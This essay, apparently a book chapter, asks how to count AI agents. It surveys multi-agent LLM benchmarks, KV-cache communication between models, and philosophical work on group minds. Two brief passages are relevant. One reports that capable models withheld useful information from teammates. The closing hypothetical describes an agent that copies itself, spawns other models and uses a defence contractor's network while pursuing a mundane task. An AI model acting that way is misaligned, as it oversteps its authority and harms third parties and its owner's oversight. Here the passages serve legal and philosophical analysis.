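If three copies of a model read the same history and differ only in their latest instructions, it is hard to find a good reason to count them as three agents. They resemble the voices in a reasoning trace, which also share everything written so far. The number of agents can't be determined from the transcript, because three copies and one model writing in several voices can produce the same text.

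Two copies of a model are harder to replace with a single conversation when each has private information. Suppose one copy is selling a bicycle and will accept $200, another is buying and will pay up to $300, and neither can see the other's limit. If one conversation contains both limits, the model has access to the buyer's limit when it writes the seller's offer. A program could hide each limit while the model writes for the other side, but then it would have to keep two separate histories, which is the feature that made the buyer and the seller look like two agents.

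### What a message can't add

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general argument for using one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Because the messages come only from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

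I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I again denotes mutual information, and this rule is called the data processing inequality. Suppose a document identifies which of four equally likely suspects is guilty, and an agent who has read it may send a colleague only one yes-or-no answer. The document contains two bits of information about the culprit, and the message contains at most one. The colleague can narrow the list to two suspects but then has to guess between them.

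The best possible reader of C therefore makes no more mistakes than the best possible reader of M. An agent with the full context could write the messages itself and then apply any method that works on them. It would do just as well, and it might do better by using information the messages left out.

The inequality doesn't account for the work of finding an answer. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds no information, but it saves work for anyone who needs them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes this qualification about a closely related proof, which shows that messages add no information when every agent has the same evidence. A real model does better with more computation, and sending messages is one way to use it. The argument also fails if agents can look things up, because their messages may then contain facts that were never in C.

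Tran and Kiela therefore tested whether actual models behave as the inequality suggests. They used questions whose answers depend on several linked facts, and gave each of four models the same limit on thinking tokens whether it ran as a single agent or as a team of agents. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, other agents worked through them in order, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the ensemble, a judge model picked one of several separate answers, so the ensemble was a small multi-agent system by the definition in *PACE*. The table gives the average scores.

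| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly ahead. At 10,000 it was still ahead of the sequential team, but its lead over debate and the ensemble was too small to mean much. The sequential team and the debaters beat the single agent at 100 tokens, a limit too low for any system to reason usefully. These results suggest that splitting a fixed budget rarely helps on questions like these. However, the models didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and Tran and Kiela could measure the Gemini models' thinking only approximately.

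### When separate agents help

The inequality compares a team with an agent that can read everything and make full use of it, which real agents sometimes can't do. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B-A3B, working either alone or as a sequential team. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team did clearly better at 70%, perhaps because working in steps helped it separate the remaining evidence from the noise. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to how contexts become cluttered in practice. The experiment is good evidence that dividing the work can help when a context is badly corrupted, but weaker evidence that long contexts in everyday use call for a team.

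Evidence may also be divided among the agents from the start. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five Llama agents four shared clues that favoured the wrong one of four candidates, and two further clues that favoured the right one. No agent had all the clues. A vote without discussion chose correctly 7.7% of the time, since almost every agent followed the shared clues. Debate raised this to 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. A single copy of the model given all the clues chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

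The agents mostly failed to share their private clues, and every agent mentioned all of its clues on only 6% of the questions. When an agent's four colleagues all named the wrong candidate, it abandoned that candidate only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from unrelated questions. The real messages seem mainly to have kept the group from changing its first wrong answer.

The model was small and the puzzle artificial, so stronger agents might pool clues better, but ability alone may not be enough. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models were told to maximise the whole group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information, yet several capable models withheld it. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Offering a small reward for sharing helped. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*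 (2026) similarly reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

Teams have a clearer advantage when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups covering six kinds of task and nine models. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and the same total amount of computing. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages. A hybrid team combines both arrangements. The members of an independent team work alone, and a program joins their reports without comparing them.

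| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The financial task suits a team because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. By contrast, crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps, each dependent on the last. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages. A team whose agents worked independently had the lowest Minecraft score, 17.0%. In Simon's terms, the tasks that suit a team are nearly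 decomposable.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The table fits this only roughly, since the best team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks and barely better on command-line tasks. Only financial analysis shows a large gain, so whether the work divides easily seems a better guide than the threshold.

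The researchers report two measures of how errors grow. The first is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computing went into failures of coordination. This error amplification was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 with centralised checking. The second is how often the agents failed. Averaged over all the tasks, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Neither 17.2 nor 4.4 explains much by itself, because the estimate no longer predicted success on its own once the researchers had taken the other features of the teams into account.

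### Larger teams

In the same study, the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns, and the fitted curve gives 157 for a team of ten. Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. But one of the models they used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, and they tested no team larger than nine.

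By 2026, developers were running teams of dozens of agents on large programming and mathematical projects. The predicted ceiling doesn't apply directly to these teams, because it assumes that ten agents must share the computing that one agent would have used, about 4,800 tokens in the experiments. A developer who wants a big project finished quickly can give each new agent its own budget. A single agent might do the same work for the same money but take many times as long, and its context might not hold the whole project.

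Large projects of this sort also allow outside checks. A compiler or a proof checker can reject bad work no matter how many agents approve of it. If a checker in the conformity example let through every good correction but blocked nine out of ten changes from right to wrong, b would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and talk would keep helping until about 97% of the agents were right. A fair comparison would give the same checker to the single agent, though, which could also use it to catch its own mistakes.

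### What a score can show about the number of agents

Developers can use performance scores to decide which arrangement to use, but the scores don't determine how many agents there are. Five people who choose chess moves by vote may lose to the best player among them, but they are still five people. Similarly, an ensemble may outperform each of its members without becoming an agent.

The experiment with divided clues is relevant because it resembles the tests on split-brain patients. Each Llama agent could read and write fluently, and the agents could exchange enough text to share a few clues, yet the group couldn't do what one copy with all the clues did easily. By this test the five agents were poorly integrated. If a team passed and did better than a team that received irrelevant messages, that would show that information had moved between its members.

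The models that withheld information are evidence of a different kind of separateness. The experts inside a mixture-of-experts model share one hidden state, so they cannot withhold anything from each other. An agent with its own context can know something that the other agents don't and leave it out of its messages. Two copies of one model can therefore be two agents by List's conditions, since they may represent the world differently and act on what they represent. An agent that withholds a fact doesn't necessarily have a rival goal, because it may not have seen that the fact was useful.

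Whether the team is also a group agent depends on what explains its behaviour. In a centralised team, the goal and the plan may both be in the context of the agent that assigns the work, and the others then resemble the sailors who take bearings for a navigator. A better candidate for a group agent would be a team whose plan is spread over shared files, so that no member has read all of it, and which continues the same project after every original member has been replaced. We would need the team's own goals and records to explain what it does next. Its members would still be easy to tell apart, because everything that passes between them is text that an outsider could read. They would be harder to tell apart if they exchanged internal states.

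## Agents that share internal states instead of text

When agents communicate in text, the sender has to put its findings into words, and the reader has to compute its own internal states from those words. Latent communication skips both steps by passing internal states directly between models. Most recent experiments pass the KV cache, a model's stored keys and values. These experiments show what happens to two agents when they can exchange much more information.

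### How much passes with each token

A model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits with each token it writes, because 17 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 131,072 possibilities. The internal states a model caches for each token are far larger. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) reports 144 KiB per token for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers.

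| For one token in Qwen3-8B | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 1 | about 17 |
| Hidden state at one layer | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| KV cache, all layers | 73,728 | 1,179,648 |

The cache takes up about 69,000 times as much space as the token, but it can't contain more information than the text it was computed from. Suppose one copy of the model reads a letter of 100 tokens, which carries at most 1,700 bits. The letter's cache takes up almost 15 megabytes, but a second copy could compute every number in it from the letter, so sending the cache only saves the second copy that computation.

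Sharing a cache can pass on more than a text summary. An agent that has read 40,000 tokens and writes a 200-token message passes on at most 3,400 bits, while its cache may retain much of what the message leaves out. A single cache entry can also hold information from earlier tokens. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the entries for the examples before it answered. It got 62.3% right, compared with 58.4% when it had never read the examples and 63.4% when it kept all the entries. The entries for the question therefore held most of what was useful in the examples.

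Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that one hidden state of Qwen3-8B could express as much as 377 tokens. The figure matches a count in which each of the state's 4,096 numbers has three distinguishable values, which gives about 6,500 bits, a tenth of the state's raw size. This is an estimate of capacity, and agents may use much less. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that in a system of four agents that exchange hidden states, the vast majority of the space goes effectively unused.

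### Two copies, one cache

Suppose copy A of a model has read a letter and copy B has a question about it. The copies have the same parameters, so they turn tokens into keys and values in the same way, and a program can put A's cache in front of B's. To compute its next token, B compares its query with all the keys at once and gets

o = (α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + (β₁w₁ + … + βₙwₙ)

where A computed the v's from the letter, B computed the w's itself, and all the weights together add up to 1. Nothing in the calculation marks a value as A's.

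The result depends on when B loads the cache. If B loads it before reading the question, and the question's token positions continue from the letter's, B then computes the same numbers as a single model that had read the letter and then the question. Zou and colleagues prove that receiving a cache is in this sense equivalent to reading the other agent's output. If B has already read the question, its cache entries for the question don't reflect the letter, and only what B computes from then on can draw on both.

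The LatentMAS system needs no training. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, all running the same model. Each agent can take up to 80 "latent steps", in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as teams that exchanged text, and Rossi and colleagues reported that it was 2.8 to 4.6 points more accurate on average.

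It is unclear how much of that gain comes from communication. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that the system did as well or better on mathematics and science without any transfer between the agents. On programming, agents that shared internal states beat a single agent, but agents that exchanged text did much better than either.

Whole caches also become too large to be practical. Rossi and colleagues gave three copies of Qwen3-8B different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and asked a fourth copy a question that depended on several of them. With all three caches loaded, the fourth copy never had enough room left to answer. Their method, CacheBack, uses the question to select the relevant positions in each sender's cache. With a quarter of the positions, the fourth copy got 55.3% of 50 tasks right, compared with 40.7% when the others wrote it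 reports, and took about a third as long.

### Models with different weights

One model may be unable to use the numbers in another model's cache. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, tested pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape, so that one can replace the other. On a multiple-choice science exam, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.7% with its own cache. With the 1.7-billion model's cache, it scored 24.4%, about the rate for guessing among four options. The drop was much smaller for the 4-billion model, which scored 87.0% with its own cache and 83.5% with the 8-billion model's.

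Mixing the two caches worked better than swapping them:

new cache = θ × sender's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache

With θ at 0.5, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than it did alone on all four of Khare's tests. On one of them it scored 86.6%, above the 85.0% that the 8-billion-parameter model scored alone. Averaging two unrelated codes would produce noise, so these two models must already share part of a code. Training within one model family may produce this overlap, though it didn't for the smaller pair.

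Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, examined how close the codes have to be. One copy of a small Qwen model read a passage, and another read the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out. The researchers then gave the second copy either keys and values or hidden states from the first, and either added them to the second copy's own or replaced its own with them.

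| What passes | No help | Full passage | Replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 18% | 66.5% | 0% | 69.5% |
| Hidden states | 20% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 43.8% |

The rows use different measures of accuracy, so scores can only be compared within a row. For the 0%, Deng and colleagues replaced each key with the most similar of 6,000 keys that the same model had produced while reading other texts, rather than swapping in the other copy's cache. With its own exact keys, the model scored its usual 66.5%. The 69.5% required some training of the receiver's attention, and without it the score was 55.5%. To replace the hidden states, the program had to know where in the passage the missing answer belonged, which a working agent wouldn't know.

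Similar keys fail because each key's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other keys. Suppose a query gives the key for the right word a score of 10 and another key a score of 8. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If a similar substitute for the first key scores 7, the right word's weight falls to 0.27, and the model mostly draws on the wrong word.

The same study also tested senders that differed slightly from the receiver. It compared their caches by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A version of the receiver's model tuned to follow instructions had a similarity of 0.9994, and the receiver used its cache as effectively as an identical copy's. A version tuned for programming, at 0.9933, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did one tuned for mathematics. With a sender from another model family, nothing the researchers tried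 beat a control in which the sender, like the receiver, hadn't seen the answer.

### Training a translator

Models without a common code need a translator. In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same question, and for each of the receiver's layers a small network F computes a correction from the two caches:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

Fu and colleagues trained these networks on up to 500,000 examples of ordinary assistant conversations and left both models unchanged. The receiver was on average 6.4 to 14.2% more accurate than the models working alone. Compared with exchanging text, it was about 3 to 5% more accurate and 2.5 times as fast.

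The translator takes up 956 megabytes for two models with 1.1 billion parameters between them. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) found that a 13-megabyte translator can do slightly better. They also dropped the requirement that both models read the same text. Two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each received five of ten paragraphs, including one of the two needed to answer a question. The method compressed the sender's cache into a fixed-size summary, which the receiver combined with its own cache. The receiver gave the exact answer 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% when the sender wrote up to 200 tokens instead. This gain of about five percentage points took a lot of extra bandwidth, since the summary, stored at 16 bits per number, is about 270 times as large as the most that 200 tokens can carry.

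Some of those five points probably don't come from bandwidth. A single copy that read all ten paragraphs gave only 16.8% exact answers, although it had all the evidence. The translator had trained on questions of the same kind, and the single copy hadn't. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of transferring information from the effect of this training.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar puzzle with its work on dense latent communication. Its translator first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have made by reading the sender's text, and then learns to help the receiver answer. In one experiment, two agents each held a document and a third had to combine them. The third agent gave exact answers 56.0% of the time when it received translated caches, 23.8% when the other two sent it the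 complete documents as text, and 35.9% when it had everything in its own prompt.

In the main test, only the sender saw the question, so the receiver could not have answered by adapting to the exam. Across six ordered pairs of Qwen3 models and six exams, the translated cache beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations. On school mathematics problems, receivers scored 82% to 91% with the translated cache and 19% to 57% with text messages. Cache-to-Cache was at a disadvantage because it was designed for models that read the same question. When the receiver could also see the question, text won on a general knowledge exam and in five of six comparisons on a medical one.

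The receiver needs less of the sender's cache when it also has the question. Chen and colleagues divided the cache of a 4-billion-parameter model into 288 parts and passed some or all of them to another copy of the model. When the second copy had the question, it solved 88.3% of the school problems using 10 parts and 91.7% using all 288. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

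In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the translator read both models' caches before it selects what to pass on. They tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, splitting the evidence between the two models in each pair. Their method scored 52.4 on average, compared with 48.9 for text, though text scored higher on one of the five tasks. So even models from different companies can learn a common code, at least for answering particular kinds of question.

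### Does it matter which message arrives?

A trained translator might help by tuning the receiver to the exam, whatever the sender has to offer. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, checked this by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did with text in the debate among Llama agents. Here are the scores on a science exam for one pair of small models:

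| Method | No message | Unrelated message | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | 39.1% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Draft-KV | 39.1% | 38.2% | 55.4% |

The two methods are nearly equal in the last column. But with Cache-to-Cache, the receiver got almost all of its gain even when the message was about something else. Better senders also helped little, since the receiver's score on a knowledge exam rose by only 3.5 points across senders whose own scores differed by about 30. LatentMAS depended only slightly more on the message's content, with 0.6 points of its 4.9-point gain on the science exam coming from getting the right message.

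In Draft-KV, which Wu and colleagues designed to pass this test, the sender drafts an answer and the receiver gets the cache of the draft. With an 8-billion-parameter sender, a half-billion-parameter receiver scored 78.0% on the knowledge exam, compared with 37.5% alone and 36.4% with unrelated messages. The receiver clearly used the messages, but they included the answers of a sender that scored 75.0% alone. When the researchers used a smaller sender and sent the cache of the question instead of the draft, the right message was no more useful than an unrelated one. Much of the gain could therefore come from the weak model adopting the strong model's answers.

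Better evidence comes from questions whose supporting facts the researchers divided at random between the two models. On one set, the sender scored 35.2% alone, the receiver scored 32.3% alone, and the receiver with the sender's cache scored 42.5%. The receiver scored 34.6% when it got the same draft as text. The pair scored higher than either model alone in seven of 14 such comparisons. In those seven, the receiver combined what it had read with what the other model had read.

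### Are there still two agents?

The two copies of a model that bargain over a bicycle each have a secret price limit. If each loads the other's whole cache, the next offer from either side can take both limits into account. A single model given both sets of instructions would make much the same offer, so there is no longer a good reason to count two agents. A copy that passes on only selected parts of its cache, as in CacheBack, can leave out its limit, just as it could in a text message.

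Even a complete exchange joins the copies only until they resume working separately, because each then adds entries that the other lacks. For example, if the seller's owner tells it that a lower price would be fine, the seller again knows something the other copy doesn't.

To stay joined, both copies would have to write to the same cache, so that each could use every token as soon as the other produced it. They would then be rather like the experts in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model, which work side by side on one hidden state. But the copies could still make different choices. Suppose the shared cache lists two equally good flights and both copies can book. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one copy might book the morning flight and the other the evening flight, leaving the customer with two tickets even though neither copy was missing any information. A program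 could prevent this by making one copy wait until the other's choice is in the cache.

By List's conditions, the copies are one agent roughly as long as neither can know something the other doesn't and a single decision determines what both do. Both conditions can be met to different degrees. Two copies might share everything about the flights and nothing about the bicycle, and they might update each other after every token or once an hour. No particular bandwidth turns two agents into one, though it is very hard to share everything through a channel as narrow as text.

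Extra bandwidth does not help two different models unless they share a code. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the programming version passed on as many numbers as the instruction-following version, but the receiver could do almost nothing with them. A translator can supply the code, but one that compresses a whole cache into a fixed summary looks like an interface between two components in Haugeland's sense, whereas two copies that read one cache have no such interface. The need for a common code may also help explain why B.T.'s centimetre of fibres unites more than the Hogan twins' bridge does.

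A common code is not enough to make several agents one, because a thousand separate conversations with one model all use the same code. Cutting the link doesn't tell us how many agents there were, either. In Cache-to-Cache and Draft-KV, each model answers alone again when engineers remove the translator, which suggests that there were two agents before. But each hemisphere also keeps working after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, and few people would conclude that the patient had been two people before the operation.

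## Arguments that the line between one agent and many disappears, and replies

Copies of an AI model can merge by degrees, and surgeons can partly separate the halves of a brain, so it is sometimes unclear how many agents there are. Some philosophers go further and argue that there is no deep difference between an individual mind and a well-organised group.

1. An individual mind consists of many parts, none of which has that mind.
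2. The parts make up a mind because of how they work together, whatever they consist of and wherever they are.
3. A group of people also consists of many parts that work together.
4. So a group that worked together in the right way would have a mind as literally as a person does, and minds and groups differ only in degree.

The claim that organisation is all that matters comes from functionalism, the view that its causes and effects are what make something a pain or a belief. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In state 1, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. Two clerks behind a counter could follow the same rules, and the pair would then be in state 1 or state 2 as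 literally as the machine is. Although nobody thinks the machine wants a nickel, functionalists think a desire is the same sort of thing as state 2, within a far more complicated set of rules.

If functionalism is true, a group could have a mind, but it doesn't follow that any actual group has the right organisation, or that one agent and many are the same thing. If a company of 50 people is itself an agent, there are 51 agents, whereas 50 people sheltering from the rain are only 50 agents. Even if the difference between one agent and many is a matter of degree, it can still be real, like the difference between bald people and people with plenty of hair.

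### The case for group minds

The philosopher Georg Theiner calls the conventional view standard individualism about minds. It holds that only individuals have minds, and that no part that helps to make up a mind has a mind of its own. Bryce Huebner's *Distributing cognition* (2008) challenges the first claim. It begins with his cat, Nutmeg, who paws at his face at night when her bowl is empty. The best explanation is that she wants food and believes that pawing will get it. Huebner thinks we have the same kind of reason to say that Hewlett-Packard believes it should respond to a rival's deal with a search engine.

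He admits that useful predictions aren't enough. People also say that a thermostat thinks it is colder than it is, or that grass seeds think winter is over after a night in the freezer. He cites an experiment in which Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people sets of shapes moving together on a screen. Almost everyone described the groups as having goals, saying for example that the blue circles were trying to stop the green triangles. Since circles on a screen don't try to do anything, the experiment shows only how readily people attribute goals to groups.

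Huebner has a better reply to the objection that a group can't represent anything beyond what its members represent. He points out that a person's representations often depend on representations in smaller systems within the brain, but we don't conclude that the person represents nothing. A group's beliefs could likewise depend on its members' beliefs and still be real, though this argument doesn't establish which groups have beliefs.

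Huebner's later book, *Macrocognition*, sets strict limits on which groups have mental states. According to Wringe's review, Huebner thinks we should not attribute mental states to a group if its organisation serves the goals of a few powerful people, if its behaviour arises from simple rules that each member follows, or if its members already have the same kind of ability as the group. The court with three judges seems to fail the last condition. Huebner thinks that some teams of crime-scene investigators and the particle physicists at CERN qualify, but that molecular biologists don't, because they organise their research differently.

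With these limits, Huebner's claim is easier to believe but gives less support to the view that the line between one agent and many disappears. Wringe notes that many groups other philosophers treat as standard examples of group agents would not qualify under them.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in a 2015 article that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists hold that minds are nothing more than matter organised in certain ways. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens that behave as intelligently as we do but have colonies of insects in their heads instead of neurons, and squid-like aliens whose brains are spread among detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. If we accept that these aliens are conscious, then we accept that a conscious thing can consist of smaller creatures or have gaps between its parts. The United States consists of people who exchange enormous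 amounts of information, and it defends its borders, negotiates with other countries and describes itself in speeches.

The conclusion depends on materialism, so someone who finds it absurd can take it as a reason to doubt materialism. The aliens are also better candidates for having a mind than the country is. An alien with insects in its head can hold a conversation and change the subject, which none of its insects can do. When the United States negotiates, a diplomat does the talking, and the diplomat could talk about anything without the country's help. The alien examples show that something can have a mind even if its parts are alive or have gaps between them, but they don't show that any country is organised in the right way. List's conditions for agency don't mention consciousness, so a country might also be an agent without being conscious.

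### Members that could act alone

The diplomat points to an obvious difference: the members of a group can act alone, and the parts of a person can't. Rupert thinks it is significant that the members of a group are almost always more flexible than the group. The US Supreme Court does little besides issue decisions, but each justice can also cook, tell jokes and raise children. A person, by contrast, is more flexible than their parts.

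Biology has counterexamples to a sharp line between one agent and many. In one kind of slime mould, single cells live and feed separately in the soil. When food runs out, thousands of them crawl together and form a slug, which moves towards light as one body. About a fifth of the cells then die to form a stalk that lifts the others. The slug looks like a single organism, although its parts were living alone a few hours earlier.

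Epilepsy surgery provides another counterexample. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe seizures, and the child can grow up to talk and make plans with the other one. One hemisphere can therefore support an agent, but a person with both is still one agent.

We can answer both cases by asking what the parts do now instead of what they could do if separated. There is no good evidence that either hemisphere has plans of its own while the corpus callosum is intact, but an employee does have them, even during working hours. This is a good way to tell whether a collection contains agents, but not whether it is one itself. Rupert allows that the members' being more flexible than the group may not by itself refute group minds. This difference in flexibility is also smaller for a country, which can run schools, forecast the weather and fight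 a war at the same time, although Rupert could reply that different people do these things and that little connects them.

### Tighter connections

The parts of a brain also exchange far more information than the members of a group do. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits per second on average across 17 languages. If each of the 250 million fibres in the corpus callosum carried only one bit per second, the hemispheres would exchange more than six million times as much information as two people taking turns to talk.

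However, the patient B.T. behaved as one person with only a centimetre of those fibres, so the amount of information can't be all that matters. Speed may not be essential either. Block considers the objection that a mind made of people passing messages would be too slow to count. He replies that we might meet intelligent beings who looked almost lifeless until time-lapse films showed them conversing, and who would need slow-motion films of us. A company's departments might likewise seem unconnected over an hour but closely coordinated over a year, as the rooms in Simon's building do when we watch for days.

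Integration is therefore a matter of degree, with no natural border between one agent and many. Few humans fall in the middle, because almost everyone has an intact brain with no physical link to another. Split-brain patients and the Hogan twins are rare exceptions. Engineers can build AI systems with any degree of integration, so for AI the lack of a border matters in practice.

### A mind made of minds

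A stricter way to keep minds and groups apart is to deny that one mind can be part of another, which is Theiner's second claim. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and adds that no organism that can feel pain has parts that separately have the kind of organisation that makes feeling pain possible. He adds this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain.

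Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the eyes and ears switch on lights inside it, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. A crowd of little men works there, each with one simple job. One of them waits until the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together they follow the same rules as your brain, so functionalists must say that the whole system has your thoughts and feelings. In another version, a billion people in China do the men's work by radio for an hour.

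Block doubts that either system would feel anything. He admits that grey brain tissue doesn't look any more capable of feeling than a crowd of little men. But we know that brains can have feelings, because we have both. We also know that somebody designed the robot to imitate us, which would explain its screams even if it felt no pain.

Even so, Block rejects Putnam's solution. If the rule is that a creature that feels pain can't consist entirely of sentient parts, it doesn't exclude the robot, whose artificial body isn't sentient. If the rule is that such a creature can't have any sentient parts, then a pregnant woman or a person with sentient parasites couldn't feel pain. The remaining option is to exclude only creatures whose sentient parts play a crucial role in their organisation.

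Against this, Block imagines people much smaller than an electron. They build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them so that together they behave exactly like ordinary carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle in their part of the universe and eat plants grown from this material, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Your synapses work as they always did. Block thinks you would be just as able to think and feel pain, even though the behavior of your matter depends on the pilots.

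This is a strong counterexample to a general ban on nesting, since you would meet the definition of a group agent and still be the person you were before. But the pilots keep the chemistry going without doing your thinking, and no psychologist or neurologist could detect the change. The little men in the robot, by contrast, carry out the steps of its thinking themselves. Block concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. A company is more like the robot, since its decisions come from its members' reasoning.

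The philosopher Tom Cuda replied to Block in 1985 with a gradual version of the robot. Suppose a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with little people who send exactly the same signals. You go on saying that the coffee smells good, and nobody can detect any change. If the finished robot feels nothing, your feelings must either have vanished with a single replacement or have faded while you sincerely reported that they hadn't, and both are hard to believe. Cuda's reply is good evidence that having little people for parts doesn't by itself remove feelings. It gives less support to the idea that countries and companies have feelings, because the little people copy the organisation of a human brain, which no country or company has.

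Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Suppose a brain has a Φ of 10 and each hemisphere has a Φ of 6. By this rule there is one conscious subject, the whole brain. If an operation reduces the Φ of the whole brain to 2 and leaves each hemisphere at 6, there are two subjects, one in each hemisphere.

The exclusion rule would also solve a puzzle about overlapping minds. *Minds and Material Composition* asks exactly which collection of neurons has a given experience. If a pattern of activity is enough for the experience, your brain has it, and so does your brain minus any one idle neuron, because the pattern is still there. Each idle neuron gives another such collection, so without something like the exclusion rule, your head might contain billions of minds.

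But the rule has a consequence that is very hard to accept. If engineers linked a thousand people's brains more and more closely, all thousand people would lose consciousness the moment the network's Φ exceeded every member's, even if they went on talking normally. The rule also counts conscious subjects, not agents. Under List's conditions, a sales department with its own budget and plans could be an agent inside a company that is also an agent.

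### A single point of view

If you want bread and know that the shop closes at five, you have a reason to leave soon. If only a stranger knows when it closes, neither of you has that reason until one of you speaks. The philosopher Carol Rovane builds an account of agency on facts like this. She holds that an agent has one rational point of view, meaning roughly that it is committed to making its beliefs and aims fit together and to acting on them as a whole.

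People don't fully achieve unity, as Cheever's broken plans show. Rovane can still count such a person as one agent, because she requires a commitment to unity, not complete success. But on her view the number of human bodies doesn't determine the number of agents. Several people who reason together from the standpoint of a shared project can be one agent, and a human being who pursued unconnected projects from separate standpoints could be more than one. Rovane keeps a line between one agent and many, but it no longer separates individual human beings from groups.

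Wringe describes a dispute over whether the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a group agent. Rovane uses it as an example of group agency because members of its teams often reasoned from the point of view of the whole project. Huebner disagrees, arguing that the project's organisation served the goals of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. This reason is doubtful, since Oppenheimer directed only the Los Alamos laboratory, while General Leslie Groves ran the whole project for a government with its own goals.

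Wringe raises a different objection, that Huebner treats mental states as something scientists posit to explain behaviour, but we also attribute beliefs to one another in order to talk, bargain and complain. Someone who had to deal with the Manhattan Project might sensibly have treated it as one agent even if Oppenheimer's goals explained everything it did. That would be a good reason to talk about the project as one agent, but it would not by itself show that the project met List's conditions.

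### Counting AI agents by their goals

Lawyers may soon need to decide how to count AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who asks an AI agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches a group of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say how many agents were involved.

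Knowing which human is responsible is useful, but Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need to deter AI agents directly, because their owners can't foresee or supervise everything they do. They therefore propose to count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Conscious experience and hardware don't matter for this purpose.

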